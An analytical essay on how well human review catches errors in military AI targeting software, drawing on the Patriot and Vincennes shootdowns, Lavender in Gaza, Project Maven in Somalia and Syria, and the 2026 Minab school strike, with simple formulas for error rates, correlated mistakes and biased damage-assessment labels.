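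Real consequences could also make operators less careful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because they can share the blame with it if things go wrong. Refusing a strike is risky in war, since the launcher may be real and may fire on the operator's own side. An officer who expects to be blamed for letting that happen has a reason to approve doubtful targets. None of the participants had to weigh that risk.

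## How human review changes the error rate

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 70 percent of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 10 percent of the right ones. That leaves 84 approved targets, of which 3 are wrong. Review has cut the error rate from 10 percent to 3.6 percent, but the reviewer has also rejected 9 valid targets.

If 10 recommendations are wrong, a hurried reviewer might stop only 20 percent of them, so 8 get through. If the software also produces ten times as many recommendations at the same error rate, 80 wrong ones get through, each with a human approval.

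Write *w* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* for the share of wrong ones the reviewer stops, and *t* for the share of right ones the reviewer stops. Then

error rate after review = *w*(1 − *s*) / [*w*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *t*)].

If a reviewer refuses right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, the error rate doesn't change. Suppose a model recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who refuses one in ten at random approves 90 targets, of which 9 on average are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 percent. Review lowers the rate only if the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones better than chance. That takes something the model lacks, such as a second sensor, a call to a nearby unit, or enough experience to recognize a fuel tanker that the model labeled a launcher.

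*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system watching hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit with his head down. The system gave that camera a low priority. An analyst found the man by rewinding the footage and recognising his walk, but looked only because another sensor had suggested that he had left the building. Without that cue, there would have been nothing on the screen to review.

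### Errors that model and reviewer share

Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the building became a clinic two years ago. The model nominates it because of that entry, and the reviewer approves it after checking the same entry. Checking the entry more carefully would not help. If 4 of 10 wrong recommendations come from such records, and the reviewer stops 70 percent of the other 6, about 6 wrong targets get through, compared with 3 if the reviewer stopped 70 percent of all 10.

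Let *e*ₘ be the model's error rate and *e*ᵣ the error rate the reviewer would have alone. The correlation *ρ* measures how far they err on the same cases. The chance that both are wrong is

*e*ₘ*e*ᵣ + *ρ*√(*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)*e*ᵣ(1 − *e*ᵣ)).

If the model and the human reviewer are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. This rises to 5.5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 percent, the same as without review, if the correlation is 1.

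Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the example of two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time. If they trained at the same place and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would disagree in only 7.5 percent of cases. Someone who always sided with the correct radiologist when they disagreed would be right only 79 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, that figure would be 86 percent.

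Guo and colleagues argue that above a certain correlation between the person and the model, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can do better than the more accurate of the two. Their formula for this threshold is exact only when both are little better than chance, so its numbers warrant caution. The result also doesn't cover people who look for new information, as a good target reviewer would.

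Software that checks other software has the same problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on code review, points out that two models of the same family share training data and blind spots, so together they miss nearly as much as one of them alone. A military that has one language model draft a course of action and another from the same family criticise it should expect the second to catch few of the first one's errors.

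### Confidence figures from simulated cases

Reviewers with limited time need to know which recommendations to doubt. Many systems display a confidence figure, but it helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90 percent of the findings shown with 90 percent confidence are correct. Testers check this by sorting findings into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

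A model's confidence helps a reviewer find errors only if it is lower for wrong findings than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that shows 90 percent for every finding, and is right 90 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the 10 percent that are wrong. Guo and colleagues cite work by Li and Steyvers (2025) showing that a less accurate AI can help a team more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

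Developers usually calibrate a model's confidence scores on held-out data that resemble the training data. If both come from a simulator, a score of 90 percent means the model is right 90 percent of the time on simulated images. Real images have more noise and clutter, and the model may still show 90 percent for findings that are right only 60 percent of the time. An operator who can check only some of the findings will sensibly skip those marked 90 percent, expecting 10 errors in every 100 but letting through 40.

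An operator who accepts a wrong output because the model's confidence score was too high has reasoned correctly from bad information. The usual definition counts this as automation bias, but training operators to be more sceptical would not correct the score. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector would have misled careful and careless operators equally.

A model's confidence can be too high even if every simulated image is flawless, because developers often generate equal numbers of targets and harmless objects. If developers calibrated the launcher detector from the first section on a half-and-half synthetic set, its flags would have an average confidence of about 98 percent. Where one object in 100 is a launcher, only 31 percent of those flags would be right. Developers can correct for this by rescaling the odds that a flag is right from 45 to 1 down to 45 to 99, but they need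 the real base rate to do so. In a war, they can only guess at that rate, and the guess soon goes out of date.

As with accuracy, a few real cases can show that a confidence figure is far too high, but distinguishing 90 percent from 85 percent takes roughly 200 real findings.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer misclassified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether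 to fire, and they fired.

People often cite the case as an example of blind trust in a machine, and there is good evidence for that. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

But the battery's crew also had very little to check the computer against. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The computer was already using the missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so the query only gave the operators the same misleading evidence. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence thinks the crew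 would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had seen a wider picture of the airspace, but the equipment for that was still on its way from the United States.

In the second shooting, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were wrong.

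The base rate made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, there would have been as many false missiles as real ones. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not the conditions of this war.

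Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operator training didn't cover it. He warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often use the case as the opposite of Patriot. For instance, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise this.

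In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. That was a matter for human judgement. Aegis had not identified the aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to overrule.

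The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after an operator picked up a military transponder code. The operator's equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and may still have been receiving signals from the area around the airfield, where another aircraft could have sent the code.

Aegis did have the altitude right. The airliner was climbing, but 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, one of the crew reported that it was descending. Three others supported him, though Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the error.

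The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an account in which the ship's computer merged the airliner's track with one from another ship, gave it a new number, and reassigned the old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. On this account, the crew did not reject any information from the system, but got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft because they used the old track number.

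Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the decision. Readers may want to discount that judgement, because in his review he cleared the crew and put most of the blame on Iran. He did, however, recommend that the main display show whether a contact is climbing or descending.

The case also involved too much trust in the Aegis radar on the Vincennes. The captain of a nearby American ship, the Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily with no radar emissions typical of an F-14, and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes crew a better picture than his own.

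### When person and machine together do worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the person and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a difference usually considered small. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone.

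Much depended on which was better to start with. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was more accurate, adding people lowered its performance. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same software design and the same pool of participants for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
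| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, assume that when a person and an AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Under that assumption, the two together are more accurate than either alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when the person's answer prevails over the AI's, and the AI is right more often than wrong when its answer prevails over the person's.

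Campagner and colleagues looked at seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors alone or the AI alone. In all three, the doctors alone had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate than the doctors alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

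By their own counts, most of the loss seems instead to have come from doctors rejecting correct advice. In those four studies, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 1,339 times, but gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice only 169 times.

These results can mislead when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The careful reviewer at the start of this section stopped 7 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones, so most of the refusals were mistakes. If every decision counts equally, the review lowered accuracy from 90 in 100 to 88, which would count as a loss in an experiment. But wrong approvals fell from 10 to 3, and the review is worth having if a wrongful strike is at least 1.3 times as bad as a missed target. Most commanders would presumably put the ratio far higher.

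The main reply to Vaccaro and colleagues concerns the design of the experiments they reviewed. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. Their results were somewhat better, but the evidence is tentative, and no study had directly compared feedback with no feedback.

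The effect also depends on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose between fixed options and possible gains when they created something, such as text or a picture. Approving a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to creating something. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving people and models the parts of a task that each does better, though only three of the experiments did this.

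Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Relying on the computer works there because engineers can test a launch thousands of times against a known right answer, which nobody can do for most targeting decisions.

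### Remedies for over-trust

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its output. Berger and colleagues think the effect of explanations depends on whether people learn the right answer afterward. Explanations went with worse performance (−0.31) when participants never learned it and better performance (0.30) when they did. The second figure comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. If the pattern is real, it is probably because feedback shows people which explanations to believe. Without feedback, a fluent explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong, a possibility the Israeli experiment could not rule out. Operators rarely get such feedback in a war, so exercises with known targets are the obvious place to give it.

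Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Doctors did this in all seven medical studies, but only three studies showed a gain. Across the seven, doctors who began with the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice still gave up their answer a quarter of the time. Every group recorded a first judgement, so the studies can't show whether doing so reduced the switching. The surest benefit of recording first judgements is that an armed force can measure how often reviewers abandon right answers after seeing the software's advice. This takes time, but the force could ask for it on a random sample of cases. Talbert proposes a lighter version that shows the recommendation but hides the confidence figure until the analyst commits to a judgement. That judgement is less independent because the analyst has already seen the software's box on the screen.

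Some evidence suggests that it helps to tell operators about a system's test results and known limits. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. The West Point cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. The information has to be specific, though. Being told that the system was well tested would not have helped the Patriot crew, but a warning that the computer can misclassify a descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile might have.

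Planted errors test whether reviewers are still checking. Organisers add recommendations they know to be wrong to the queue, with a safeguard to withdraw any the reviewer approves. If a reviewer stops 21 of 30, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 52 and 83 percent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends such tests and also proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. Both methods can expose a reviewer who approves everything, but of the two, only planted errors can expose one who refuses a tenth of the recommendations at random. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, so some should come from outdated records and other sources that reviewers normally trust.

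The case for better training is mostly historical. Army investigators criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", according to Hawley, and the Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with surprises. This advice is sensible, but neither source offers a trial comparing crews trained in the two ways. Training people to rely on themselves has risks too. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Navy as favouring human decisions over automated ones, yet the crew of a Navy ship, the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an airliner in 1988.

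A minimum review time would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have killed the Patriot crew. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reasonably suggests that when a competent reviewer needs longer than the situation allows, people should set limits on the machine's actions beforehand and not pretend to review each one. Most strikes on buildings allow more time. At the average pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 57 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. The number would be several times higher if reviewers had to reject many recommendations for each one they approved. Review time helps only if the reviewer has information to consult.

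Adding a second independent source is the best-supported way to improve review, because it supplies the information that review depends on. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors. In the targeting example, the careful reviewer approved 84 targets, 3 of them wrong. A second reviewer with the same skill and separate information would let about 1 of those 3 through, but would also reject 8 more valid targets. If the second reviewer relied on the same outdated record as the first, every error caused by that record would get through.

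Talbert recommends that different people find the target and approve the strike. If both look at the same screen, they still rely on the same evidence. Someone with separate evidence also has to speak up, and the captain of the Sides, who had his own radar and the right answer, did not.

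## What wartime use shows about accuracy

In wartime, a force's software assesses thousands of real objects, far more than any exercise can stage. The force would have the test data that developers lack if it later learned what each object was. But it mainly checks targets it struck, often only from the air, and seldom checks anything the software or an operator passed over.

### Labels that depend on the strike

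Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It arises whenever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge denies bail, for example, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

Targeting has a further difficulty, because someone has to judge what a wreck used to be, and some wrong strikes look right. Let *p* be the true precision and *h* the share of wrong strikes that assessors record as right. If they never make the opposite mistake, then

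measured precision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

If assessors record nine in ten wrong strikes as right, a model with a true precision of 50 percent can have a measured precision of 95 percent.

In an invented example, a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 100, and the army strikes all of them. Sixty are launchers, 20 are fuel tankers and 20 are cranes. From the air, a wrecked crane is easy to recognise, but a burnt-out tanker looks much like a burnt-out launcher, so assessors record the cranes as errors and the tankers as launchers. The developers then retrain the detector on these records, and it flags another 100 vehicles in a similar group of 1,000.

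| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers struck | 60 | 60 |
| Tankers struck, recorded as launchers | 20 | 36 |
| Cranes struck, recorded as errors | 20 | 4 |
| Launchers missed | 40 | 40 |
| Measured precision | 80% | 96% |
| True precision | 60% | 60% |

The detector has learned to avoid the mistakes that assessors notice and make more of those they miss. Its measured score has risen by 16 points, but strikes that rely on it hit as many harmless vehicles as before.

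Measured recall looks even better, at 100 percent, because the army knows only about launchers it struck, and the detector flagged every one of those. True recall is 60 percent. Developers must also decide how to handle the 900 vehicles the detector did not flag. If they leave them out of the training data, the detector learns nothing about the 40 launchers it missed. If they label all 900 as harmless, they train it to classify those 40 launchers as harmless too. If most of the 40 stood under camouflage nets, the next version will then be more likely to classify vehicles under nets as harmless.

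An army can reduce this problem by rechecking a random sample of the objects it passed over, using a second sensor or an analyst who hasn't seen the software's answer. The sample must be large when targets are rare. The detector in the first section passed over 9,712 objects, including 10 launchers, and a random sample of 300 would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the launchers. Sampling more heavily among objects the detector almost flagged would improve the odds, but testers would need to record the sampling rate for each group and weight the results to match.

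### What damage assessors look for

The US military checks its strikes through battle damage assessment. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) describes three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

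The basic questions about a strike concern how the weapon performed more than what the target was. A missile that hits a building on an outdated list has still hit what the planners intended. A force that trained or scored its software on "target hit and destroyed" would therefore be measuring the missile's performance. It would have thousands of such records and far fewer that establish what the building was.

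The third stage could supply better labels, but commanders can have reasons not to want them. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump by finding that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. After an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2025 episode, according to Cohen's sources. The sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered the third stage for the Minab strike, but a US official told Cohen this was because a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

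Investigations of civilian harm are another possible source of labels, but few people are available to carry them out. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command (CENTCOM) had shrunk from ten people to one, who had not yet finished with the earlier strikes in Yemen. In May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. These figures don't give an error rate, because they count active investigations rather than errors, and one of the officials expected hundreds of cases.

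### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known wartime accuracy figure is for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that about 90 percent had links to Hamas.

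At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 10 percent were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people. If the 10 percent figure came from a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3 points, or a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. This assumes that the sample was representative of the whole list. If the army later lowered the score needed to put a person on the list, the error rate would have risen.

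A random sample like this is better than checking only people the army had already attacked, because it doesn't depend on which strikes took place. Its weakness is that the labels may not have been independent of the system. If staff checked each name against the same phone records and files that Lavender used, they measured their agreement with the software, and anyone wrongly marked because of an error in those files would have counted as correct. One person who had worked with the developers told the magazines that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A checker who used the same broad definition would have marked such people as correct. The sample also can't be used to estimate recall, because it contained only people the system had marked.

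Human review apparently added little. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". The magazines reported that the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man. This would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or policeman.

The Israeli military denies this account. It has said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about wording, since software that cross-references sources and gives people a score could fit both descriptions. The military's statement is also evidence of its rules rather than of how closely officers followed them, and an army can require an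 independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The officers' accounts are evidence that some of them did this, but a few unnamed people can't show how common it was.

The 90 percent figure is a second-hand report of an internal check, with no published sample, labels or definition of a link to Hamas. It does not prove Lavender's error rate or show that the system was 90 percent accurate, though people cite it for both.

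### Somalia after Maven's arrival

In December 2017, Project Maven's software arrived at an air base in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published in November 2026 by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

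These are separate claims, and the second is much easier to support. Harm can rise for many reasons, even when software makes each strike slightly safer or has no effect.

Looser rules are another possible cause of the increase in strikes. In early 2017 President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes surged from April, eight months before Maven arrived. According to a 2019 news-agency report on Amnesty International research, carried by SpaceWar, there were 34 strikes in the rest of 2017, 47 in 2018, and 24 in the first two months of 2019. That is about four a month both before and after Maven arrived, rising to twelve a month in early 2019. A before-and-after comparison that includes months before April 2017 would mix the effect of the software with the effect of the looser rules.

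Comparing April to November 2017 with 2018 would be cleaner, because the rules and the pace were similar in both periods, but it would leave only about 30 strikes before and 47 after. If one strike in ten killed civilians, that would be about three such strikes before and five after, a difference that chance alone could produce.

Total civilian deaths can also rise while deaths per military action fall. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an earlier Airwars count for Trump's first term, with 276 American strikes and ground operations and at least 134 to 174 alleged civilian deaths. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, Airwars counted 67 actions and 59 to 157 deaths. That is about 0.5 to 0.6 deaths per action under Trump, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 before. The counts are split at the change of president in January 2017, so the comparison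 doesn't show that Maven caused either the rise in total deaths or the fall in deaths per action.

All these figures depend on who counts as a civilian. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from American actions since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five. The Intercept (2019) found signs that US Africa Command may have classified every man of military age killed in an airstrike as a combatant. If so, the command would record nearly every strike that killed only men as correct, whether or not they were combatants. In the formula above, *h* would be close to 1, and a model that picked out men at random would score very well.

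Airwars' estimates also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a count with broad criteria may attribute another country's strike to the United States. Field research is more reliable but covers few cases. Amnesty found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. If Amnesty chose those five because of allegations about them, the 105 strikes in the news-agency report would not have killed civilians at the same rate.

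### Individual strikes in Syria and Iraq

Shabibi also describes a case from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

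The software correctly detected a vehicle, but its label gave no information about who was inside or why they were driving there. A developer who scored only the detection would record a notable success, since people had missed the vehicle. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review, so its own records may also list the strike as correct.

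Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book about the project. For most strikes, nobody outside the military can tell whether software was involved, and sometimes the military can't either. American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later acknowledged that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq.

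When Airwars asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target. Even an accurate record of who died would therefore do little to help measure the software's accuracy, because the force can't match the deaths to the software's recommendations.

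### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A July 2026 letter from 25 U.S. senators cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

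Satellite images show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the same compound in 2013, and show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The target database still listed the site as a naval facility in 2026.

In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times but never updated its entry in the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If every reviewer relied on the same old entry, their errors were not independent, and the extra approvals added almost no evidence that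 the site was a military target.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database behind this. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. US government auditors pointed out shortcomings in 2020.

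Old data were only part of the failure in 2026. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. In 2019, by contrast, the analyst's note was lost, so the right information did not reach the people who needed it.

It is less clear how well the final human checks worked. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but the military experts Albergotti interviewed did not know whether anyone had. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence. A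 former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the newspaper could not establish whether CENTCOM had vetted the target.

Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blame people, not AI. The compound was a fixed site on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also calls it unlikely that Claude, the language model in the Maven Smart System at the time, was the main cause. The wrong entry was years older than the model, which fits this view.

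The software may still have contributed. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and reach decisions, so "human error" may not be separable from them. According to The Decoder, Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the school was among them, or if Maven moved it up a ranking, the software helped an old mistake reach a commander faster. It also matters whether the person who approved the strike saw the warning beside the target or would have had to open another program to find it.

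Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so an internet search could have exposed it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check every target against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The idea is promising because public maps are independent of the military's database. But nobody has published a test of how many schools such a check would find, or how many false alarms it would raise on a list of thousands of sites. Commanders had also bypassed existing warnings. If a large share of the list carried the same warning about old intelligence, they had no reason to stop at this entry, and a cross-check that flagged hundreds of sites might be bypassed too.

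The officer leading the military investigation submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not publish them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, according to Cohen's sources. The sources thought commanders who were still launching strikes could have used this information to avoid mistakes.

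The Minab strike can't be used to estimate the campaign's error rate either. The world learned of this mistake because it killed more than a hundred children in a place that journalists could identify from satellite pictures. If the same database listed an empty warehouse as a barracks, and a missile destroyed it at night, probably no one would report an error. Known mistakes are mostly those that kill many civilians, so they are a poor sample of all mistakes.

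### More strikes or fewer mistakes

Some critics of targeting software worry less about its error rate than about the number of strikes it makes possible. Suppose a staff working by hand strikes 100 targets a month and gets 10 percent of them wrong, and with software it strikes 1,000 and gets 3 percent wrong. The error rate falls, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 30 a month.

More strikes can increase total civilian harm even if none of them is a mistake. The laws of war permit an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and commanders make that judgement for each attack. If lawful strikes kill one civilian each on average, 100 strikes kill 100 civilians and 1,000 strikes kill 1,000. Total harm falls only if harm per strike falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises.

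Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that speed and scale leave people less room to deliberate, including about the law. If so, the error rate would rise with the pace of targeting. The bypassed warnings before Minab are consistent with this, although a hurried staff using paper lists might have bypassed them too.

There is good evidence that the 2026 bombing campaign against Iran was unusually large. Airwars found that it hit far more sites in its first days than any recent American or Israeli campaign did. It is much harder to show that software was the reason. Producing targets faster leads to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was the limit. If the force was short of aircraft or missiles, the software would change which targets it struck, or how many staff it needed, more than the number of strikes. The opening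 strikes used existing target lists, so they could have been heavy without new software, although matching thousands of targets to aircraft in a few days would have been much harder.

The opposing claim, that better identification spares civilians, is plausible for some kinds of error. A tool that detects a playground where the database lists a barracks could save a school, and a human staff would also have made mistakes. Albergotti compares the debate with the one about self-driving cars, where one terrible accident can turn the public against a technology that causes fewer accidents overall. But researchers can count self-driving cars' failures and compare them with human drivers', because a crash usually leaves a damaged car and a police report, and the number of miles driven is usually known. After a wrong strike, the attacking force may find nothing that it recognises as a failure.

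Direct evidence for this claim is thin. Maven's early record in Somalia does not support it, and in the best-known published comparison, the software was less accurate than human analysts. Neither finding rules out a benefit from later versions, or from using software as a second check on people. The evidence against the software is also limited. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics attributed the destruction of civilian facilities in Iran to over-reliance on AI. The damage shows that strikes hit those facilities, but not that software chose them or that careful staff would have left them out.

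To test the claim that the software spares civilians, researchers could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without it, under the same rules and for the same kinds of target. To test the argument from scale, they could compare how many strikes similar headquarters carry out with and without it. Both comparisons need a log of which targets the software proposed, ranked or checked, and CENTCOM could not say whether the software was used in any of these ways for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

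## Who decides that a model has been tested enough

In the United States, who makes this decision depends on whether the model is part of a weapon. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A program that only shows recommendations to a staff officer therefore seems to fall outside it.

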